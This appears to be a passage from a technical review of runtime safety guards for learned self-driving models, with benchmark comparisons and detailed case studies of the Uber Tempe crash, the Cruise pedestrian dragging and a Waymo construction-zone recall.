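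The backup sets its speed with the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following another vehicle:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], with s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab)).

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δv the closing speed. The gap the car tries to keep, s\*, grows with v and Δv, and the car brakes harder as s falls towards s\*. Argus applies the formula to anything the car might hit, including pedestrians, and to stop lines, and uses the lowest resulting speed. If a parked vehicle or roadworks block the lane, Argus finds a way round by searching a grid of one-metre squares.

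The chosen values suit a simulator better than a road. Wang and colleagues set a to 11 m/s² and b, the formula's comfortable braking rate, to 20 m/s², about twice what tyres can manage on dry asphalt. With these and their other settings, the formula gives a desired gap of only 9.9 m for a car approaching a stationary object at 10 m/s. With a = 2 m/s² and b = 4 m/s², the desired gap would be 24 m, and the car would start braking much sooner.

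### Results with three driving models

Wang and colleagues tested Argus with three end-to-end models in the CARLA simulator. The main benchmark, Bench2Drive, has 220 short routes, each with a difficult situation. Each table cell shows the result without Argus, then with it.

| Driving model | Routes completed without a violation | Average share of route completed | Collisions per km | Stalls per km |
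|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% / 32.7% | 52% / 72% | 8.2 / 4.3 | 3.5 / 0.6 |
| UniAD | 14.1% / 39.6% | 69% / 84% | 10.7 / 4.9 | 2.3 / 0.6 |
| VAD | 17.3% / 39.1% | 62% / 84% | 10.7 / 5.2 | 3.1 / 0.9 |

Argus improved both safety and progress, roughly halving the number of collisions and helping the cars get further. However, the driving models were weak to begin with, and four or five collisions per kilometre is still far too many, even for routes chosen for their hazards.

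The Argus paper's headline figure, a 150% improvement in driving score, is misleading. It averages a 54% gain on Bench2Drive and a 247% gain on 20 long routes, where scores rose from between 0.4 and 0.8 out of 100 without Argus to about 2 with it. No model completed any of the long routes successfully.

Wang and colleagues also argue formally that the car stays safe if perception and the model of motion are accurate. But when they replaced Argus's camera-based map with the simulator's true data, about four collisions per kilometre remained with each driving model, so perception errors explain only some of the collisions. Either the motion predictions must often be wrong, or the backup must often be unable to do what the argument assumes.

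Argus took about 0.37 s to check the surroundings each time on the researchers' computers, mostly to build the map. In the simulator, 20 checks cover one second of driving. If a real car's computer were as slow, four checks would take 1.5 s. If a car travelling at 20 m/s first detected a stationary obstacle 3 s ahead, it would be only 31 m from the obstacle when the backup took over. Braking at 6 m/s², it would need 33 m to stop, even with no further delay. Argus would need much faster perception to keep its warning time on the road.

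In a further test, Apollo alone completed 12.7% of the Bench2Drive routes without a violation, compared with 30.5% with the trajectory-repair guard REDriver and 36.8% with Argus. Taking over thus had a modest advantage over repairing the plan. Both guards try to act before a violation, so the advantage may come from Argus's ability to drive round obstacles.

### Other ways of taking over

The learned guard *ADReFT* can only slow the car. It adjusts the throttle and brake but not the steering, and it replaces a command only when its own is more cautious. Cheng and colleagues trained it to recognise the last 3 s before a collision and moments when another object is less than a metre away. It detected about 80% of the moments labelled dangerous, but only a little over half of its alarms came at such moments.

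The guard chooses how hard to brake, so these alarms disrupt driving less than emergency stops would. Its changes to the throttle and brake commands averaged 0.77 and 0.72 with the two driving systems, on a scale from 0 to 2, while those of a guard that always braked hard averaged about 1.7. Cheng and colleagues do not report route completion, so it is unclear how much progress the cars lost.

Guan and Li designed their correction to return control quickly to the original driving model. One neural network estimates the chance that this model will stay safe without correction. The correction starts when the estimate drops below 0.3 and a second network predicts that recovery is possible. It ends when the estimate rises above 0.9.

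In one test, a car slowing for a red light met a vehicle entering from the side. The original model kept braking and crashed after 14.1 s. The guard first intervened at 9.0 s, about 5 s before that crash, and made the car speed up to clear the other vehicle's path. It intervened three times, for 2.1 s in total. Removing either of the first two interventions led to a crash. Without the third, the car still avoided a crash, but its smallest gap shrank from 0.53 m to 0.45 m.

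Over the full test, the guard repaired 117 of 244 unsafe scenarios but made 13 of the 1,464 safe ones unsafe. The net reduction in unsafe scenarios is 43%, slightly less than the 48% the paper gives. As with *ADReFT*, the guard could do more harm than good in ordinary traffic. At these rates, it would do so if fewer than about 1.8% of scenarios were unsafe without it. The loss of progress was negligible. The guard was active for 1.2% of the time in the safe scenarios, and the average scores for efficiency and comfort changed by less than half a point.

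A planner can make a journey fail without putting anyone on the road at risk, for example by skipping a required checkpoint, entering a restricted area or using up its fuel budget. Tsai and Hariri's guard against such errors predicts the effect of a high-level command several steps ahead and substitutes cautious lane-following if the command would make the rest of the journey impossible. They injected these faults into 108 simulated drives. The journey succeeded in 73% of them with the guard, and in 44% both with no guard and with a Simplex guard that monitored only driving safety.

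Better detection would not have prevented most of the failures. The backup took over in all 30 unsuccessful drives, and the monitor detected the fault late or not at all in only nine. Most of these failures happened in dense traffic, where slowing down in the lane did not bring the car back to its route.

*AutoAgent0* addresses this with a larger set of recovery manoeuvres. It checks for likely collisions with vehicles at least 1.5 s ahead and with pedestrians at least 3 s ahead, and it looks further ahead at speeds where the car needs more time to stop. If it rejects every proposed trajectory, it starts a recovery manoeuvre. Normal driving resumes once the manoeuvre has finished and the driving model proposes an acceptable trajectory.

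The recovery manoeuvres make the ride rougher. On a second benchmark, the success rate of the SparseDriveV2 driving model rose from 48.8% to 63.6%, but the share of driving within the comfort limits fell from 93.4% to 76.0%. A more serious limitation is that the vision-language model typically takes 4 to 5 s to choose a manoeuvre, and the simulator pauses while it does. A real car at 10 m/s would travel over 40 m in that time. The results therefore show that the manoeuvres are useful, but they don't show that the system can choose them in time. A car that has already stopped could wait, but a moving one would need a faster guard to stop it first.

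### Early guarding compared with reactive recovery

No experiment has compared a purely early guard with a purely reactive one while keeping everything else equal. In the closest test, Tsai and Hariri varied how many steps ahead their guard looked. The last column shows results from drives without injected faults.

| Steps ahead | Successful journeys | Backup actions per drive | Acceptable commands rejected |
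|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 16.8 | 1% |
| 2 | 54% | 15.4 | 2% |
| 4 | 72% | 5.2 | 8% |
| 6 | 73% | 5.5 | 11% |
| 8 | 73% | 5.5 | 2% |

Looking further ahead raised the success rate and cut the number of interventions by two thirds, presumably because the guard corrected the route while a small correction was still enough. A monitor that checked only whether the car was currently breaking a mission rule did worse still. It used the backup about 30 times per drive, and its success rate was no higher than without a guard. The rate of false rejections mostly rose with the horizon, as expected with longer predictions. The drop to 2% at eight steps is probably chance, since the test without faults seems to have used only about six drives per setting.

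Warning time is therefore useful, but how much a guard gets depends on the problem. In the examples above, Guan and Li's guard acted 5 s before a crash and Argus can act up to 3 s before one, but Guardian gets no advance warning when a process crashes. Argus combines prediction and reaction, since it tries to prevent collisions but can respond to a stalled car only after the car has stalled.

**False interventions.** Waiting for confirmation before a takeover reduces false alarms, but waiting too long leaves too little time to act. A test of Argus with UniAD on ten Bench2Drive routes varied how many checks had to find a hazard before Argus took over. When one was enough, Argus caught every violation, but only 30% of its takeovers were necessary. With four out of five, it still caught every violation, and 67% of takeovers were necessary. With eight out of ten, it missed half the violations,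 and the share of successful routes fell from 60% to 20%.

Over all the routes, 64% of Argus's takeovers were necessary, and it caught 94% of violations. Wang and colleagues count a takeover as necessary only if it comes within 3 s of a violation. Measures like this one underrate guards that act early, because a correct takeover 4 s before a violation would count as a false alarm.

**Stuck vehicles.** Stricter checks prevent collisions and strand cars. In *AutoAgent0*, a plan must reach a minimum score for safety, lane position and progress. The developers varied this minimum on 34 routes:

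| Minimum score | Successful routes | Collisions | Routes that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71% | 6 | 4 |
| 0.43 | 88% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 76% | 1 | 8 |
| 0.84 | 65% | 0 | 12 |

There were no collisions, but a third of the cars failed to arrive. The developers adopted the best value in the table, which might not be the best on other routes.

Guards that only brake have the same difficulty. With a guard based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, SparseDriveV2's driving score rose from 66.7 to 69.5, but its share of successful routes fell from 63.8% to 55.6%. The comparison is not entirely fair to the guard, because its braking took effect only if it scored higher than the original plan in *AutoAgent0*'s own scoring. In one case with animals crossing the road, a request to brake scored lower than a plan that ended in a collision. Each route was also run only once.

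Recovery manoeuvres are the best remedy for stuck cars in these studies. On the ten-route set, versions of Argus that could not drive round obstacles stalled a little more than once per kilometre, while the full version never did. Recovery complements early guarding more than it competes with it, because after a guard brakes early, the car needs a way to get moving again. A recovery manoeuvre is also much easier if the car has not yet hit anything.

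A guard is less likely to switch rapidly back and forth between controllers if it uses two thresholds instead of one. Guan and Li's guard starts correcting when the estimate falls below 0.3 and stops only when it rises above 0.9. It still intervened three times in five seconds, but because the other vehicle stopped, set off and then accelerated. In *AutoAgent0*, recovery manoeuvres reduced the number of times the guard triggered from 54 per kilometre with braking alone to 20, because the car more often got past the cause of the problem.

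**Return to normal driving.** After a car has stopped safely, its driving system may still not be ready to take over. If the system planned to drive through a parked van before the stop, it may plan to do so again. Argus avoids this by checking the system's new plans before handing back control. The best number of clean checks to require is uncertain. Argus succeeded on four of the ten routes when it required 10 checks, six with 20 and five with 40, so the results differ by only one or two routes. Recovery also does not always last. In *AutoAgent0*, 67% of recoveries led to five seconds of healthy driving by the original model.

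### Conventional software beside a learned driver

Some companies now run a more conventional system beside a learned driving model, an arrangement that resembles Simplex. The earlier examples were NVIDIA's conventional safety stack in the Mercedes-Benz CLA and the onboard layer that checks trajectories in Waymo's robotaxis. NVIDIA groups its safety work under the name Halos, which *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safety* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes as a system of hardware, software, tools and models that reaches "from cloud to car", with separate computers for training, simulation and driving. Halos is therefore much broader than a runtime guard, and readers cannot tell from the name alone what happens when two plans disagree.

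None of these accounts gives rates for takeovers, unnecessary stops or prevented collisions. Waymo's long driving record is evidence about the whole vehicle, so it does not show how much the checking layer contributes, and the driving model may seldom need that layer.

Unlike the backup in Simplex, a conventional driving stack has its own perception, prediction and planning, and is far too large to verify like a simple braking controller. Its main advantage is that it may fail in different situations from the learned model. Suppose each system misses one hazard in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same hazard once in a million. If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, such as a blinded camera, both miss the same hazard about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. The benefit depends on that shared fraction, which companies could estimate from recorded drives.

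They could also log every plan the guard rejects and simulate what would have happened without the intervention, much as researchers do with repeated drives. To be useful, the comparison would have to cover each takeover through to its end, because a backup manoeuvre can itself injure someone, as Cruise's pullover manoeuvre did.

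## Three failures on the road

Crash investigations and recall filings describe some failures on public roads in detail. The best-documented cases involve a test car in Tempe, Arizona, that suppressed its emergency braking, a robotaxi in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, and a fleet of Waymo robotaxis that could drive into closed construction zones.

### Tempe, 2018: suppressed braking

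On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The road was dry and had street lighting, there was no crosswalk, and a test operator was sitting at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

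| Time before impact | Speed | Classified as | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
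| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path; software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path; alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

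The car slowed slightly in the last 1.5 s because it was due to turn right at the next junction, not because of the pedestrian.

The sensors detected her in good time, but the software did not recognize that she was crossing. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her movement. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not included crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's likely goals. The car was about 107 m away when the sensors first detected her, and braking at 2 m/s² would have stopped it in time, even after a 0.5 s delay.

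Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of braking, or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would otherwise cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began. If the permitted braking could still prevent the collision when the delay ended, the car would brake. Otherwise the software would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make an impact less severe.

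Argus also waits for confirmation before it acts, but Uber's rule applied only when the car needed to brake very hard, which is when it had the least time to wait.

The recorded speeds put the car about 22 m from the point of impact when the suppression began. Police tests showed that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it in 21 m. Instant full braking would therefore have just avoided the collision, and full braking after a 0.2 s delay would have reduced the impact speed to about 14 mph. (NTSB gives an attentive driver an earlier deadline, about 2 s before impact, apparently because it compared the 2.1 s needed to stop with the time left at constant speed.)

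Removing the suppression alone would have helped much less. With braking limited to building up at 5 m/s³, reaching 7 m/s² takes 1.4 s, longer than the car had. The car would have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph instead of 39 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. The delay, the limit on how fast braking could build up and the rule against emergency braking just to soften an impact all made the ride smoother, but together they almost eliminated the emergency response.

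NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are expected. It objected to combining this with a design that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable. Unnecessary braking can lead to rear-end collisions. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles ran into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times while the cars were driving themselves. NTSB does not report how many of these collisions followed sudden braking, or how many false alarms the suppression had prevented.

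### The guards Uber removed

The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber's software switched it off whenever the car was in self-driving mode. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brake module could not prioritize between commands if both systems sent them.

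Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 s before impact and started braking 1.4 s before. In 17 variations the car avoided her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance. However, a British research centre also reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a standard XC90, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

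With the Volvo system off, the operator was the only remaining safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked up about a second before impact. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one a few months earlier. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to respond, and named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

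After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and left Volvo's braking on. It removed the one-second suppression, allowed hard braking to soften an impact, and kept an object's past positions when its classification changed. It also made the software account for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than 4 s before the original moment of impact.

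Uber reported that removing the suppression caused no increase in false alarms. But it had resumed testing at no more than 25 mph, much slower than the car was traveling in the fatal crash. A slower car less often has to brake hard for an uncertain detection, so the investigation did not establish how many false alarms the new design would have produced at 45 mph.

### San Francisco, 2023: a harmful pullover

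On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then pulled forward with her underneath.

Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the timelines in these documents and draws more critical conclusions.

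The pedestrian had first walked across the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 s she was in that lane, because its software predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the way. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic. 4.8 s before the robotaxi hit her, its software's predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for collisions between other road users.

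The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 s before the robotaxi did. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 s before the second impact. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment when a brake command could have prevented contact. The robotaxi sent its brake command 0.25 s before impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her either.

Exponent also suggests that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures, which leave more than 2 s between the Nissan's impact and the last chance to brake. When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was travelling at 17.6 mph and was about 23 m from where it later hit her. Braking at 1.6 m/s² after a 0.5 s delay would have stopped it short of that point. To do this, a guard would have had to treat a collision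 in the next lane as a reason to slow down. According to Koopman, Cruise staff called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an event.

The car's behaviour after the impact is harder to defend:

| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph; software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | Left front wheel runs over her |
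| 1.78 s | Car stops |
| 1.83 s | Car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 s | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger another stop |
| 8.8 s | Car comes to rest |

Cruise's software could respond to a collision with an emergency stop, which would have kept the car where it was, or by stopping in the outermost lane. It chose the second because it had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. The pedestrian was too close to the car for its lidar to detect her properly, and the software had her position wrong. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected that position and the car drove on. If the software had classified the collision correctly or the map had been right, the car would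 probably have stayed still.

The pullover dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. It was a fallback meant to bring the car to a safe stop, called a minimal risk condition. A guard that plans such a stop normally checks whether the route and the stopping place are clear, but she was under the car, where the software was not tracking any object. A left-side camera showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

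Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the usual sense. A guard like Apollo's Guardian, which reacts only to such failures, would not have acted. A simple check on wheel speeds ended the pullover. It stopped the car without identifying the cause of the wheel slip, and Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet (30 m). The check still reacted late, and the car took another 3 s to come to rest.

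The obvious alternative was for the car to wait. Exponent itself writes that an alert driver would not have continued without investigating. Koopman argues that after a probable collision with a person, the car should have needed approval from remote staff before moving. Requiring approval after every minor knock would leave more cars blocking traffic, and Cruise had already clashed with the city over robotaxis that obstructed roads and emergency crews. But remote staff connected within 5 s of this collision, so even a 10 s wait would have given them time to intervene with little disruption.

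On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars. It said in its order that the pullover "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". The regulator also accused Cruise of failing to disclose the manoeuvre at a meeting the day after the crash. By then more than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise tried to show regulators the full video, but that connection problems probably kept some of them from seeing it clearly. It also found that Cruise staff did not describe the dragging aloud. It found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead, but it did not interview the regulators.

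The published documents do not show which injuries came from the two impacts and which came from the dragging. Redactions also cover much of Exponent's analysis of the car's response after the collision, so outsiders cannot judge how easily the same mistake could have happened elsewhere.

### Waymo, 2026: closed construction zones

In June 2026, Waymo recalled the driving software on 3,871 robotaxis because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), lists 13 events and does not mention any collision or injury. However, *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (Popa, 2026) reports that one rider feared dying.

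The events came in two groups:

- **Phoenix, 11 and 19 April:** Six cars drove past signs closing a ramp and entered construction zones that had been planned in advance. Waymo's safety committee met on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced measures to improve how it identified and responded to closures.
- **San Francisco Bay Area, 18 May:** Seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the causes.

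Waymo's safety board asked for more data on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later.

Waymo already had an onboard layer that verified planned trajectories, but the filing does not mention it, so it is unclear whether that layer checked for road closures. An ordinary collision guard would probably not have intervened, because a car can drive down an empty closed lane without getting too close to another vehicle, crossing a lane line or exceeding the speed limit. To block the manoeuvre, a guard would need another safety property, such as "never enter a closed section of road", and a reliable way to tell when a section is closed.

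Adding the property would only partly solve the problem. The filing attributes the defect to "failing to recognize the construction zone", to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or to both. In the first case, a rule against entering closed roads would not have triggered. In the second, the car may have recognised the closure but given it too little weight, a conflict similar to the one between staying in the lane and avoiding a collision. The filing does not identify the other hazards, so nobody outside Waymo can tell whether they justified leaving the open lanes.

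Waymo and its cars could have responded earlier in both places. In Phoenix, the closures were planned and the ramp signs were visible before the cars reached the roadwork, so Waymo could have rerouted the cars around it. In the Bay Area, cones marked the closed lanes, and even a car that was unsure what they meant could have slowed down and asked for remote help.

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman interprets the April measures as keeping cars out of mapped construction zones, and criticises Waymo for relying on a quick fix that failed. The May events at least partly support this criticism. A list of planned closures cannot keep cars out of unlisted work zones, and it does not train the car to stay out of coned-off areas. The filing is not detailed enough to show whether the Bay Area closures were on such a list.

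Two other Waymo recalls involved similarly specific rules. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads could slow down but not stop for a flooded lane that might be impassable. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. A guard that checked only whether the car had stopped would have missed this, so the property has to cover the whole time the bus is signalling.

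The first version of the construction-zone filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms, but the amended version of 2 July gives more detail. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may already be inside one. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned closures and expanded the remote help available to a car that enters a zone. The remedy therefore acts both before and after a car enters a zone. Slowing down inside a zone gives the car more time to avoid workers and equipment, although the violation has already happened.

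Every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June. Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that public freeway rides returned in Phoenix on 29 July, with Miami, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area to follow.

Waymo's recall filing contains no test results for the remedy. It also omits the number of construction zones the cars had handled correctly, so the 13 events are not enough to calculate a failure rate. The new software could also make a car mistake a few stray cones for a construction zone and slow down in fast traffic, so judging the remedy would require figures for both missed closures and unnecessary slowing.
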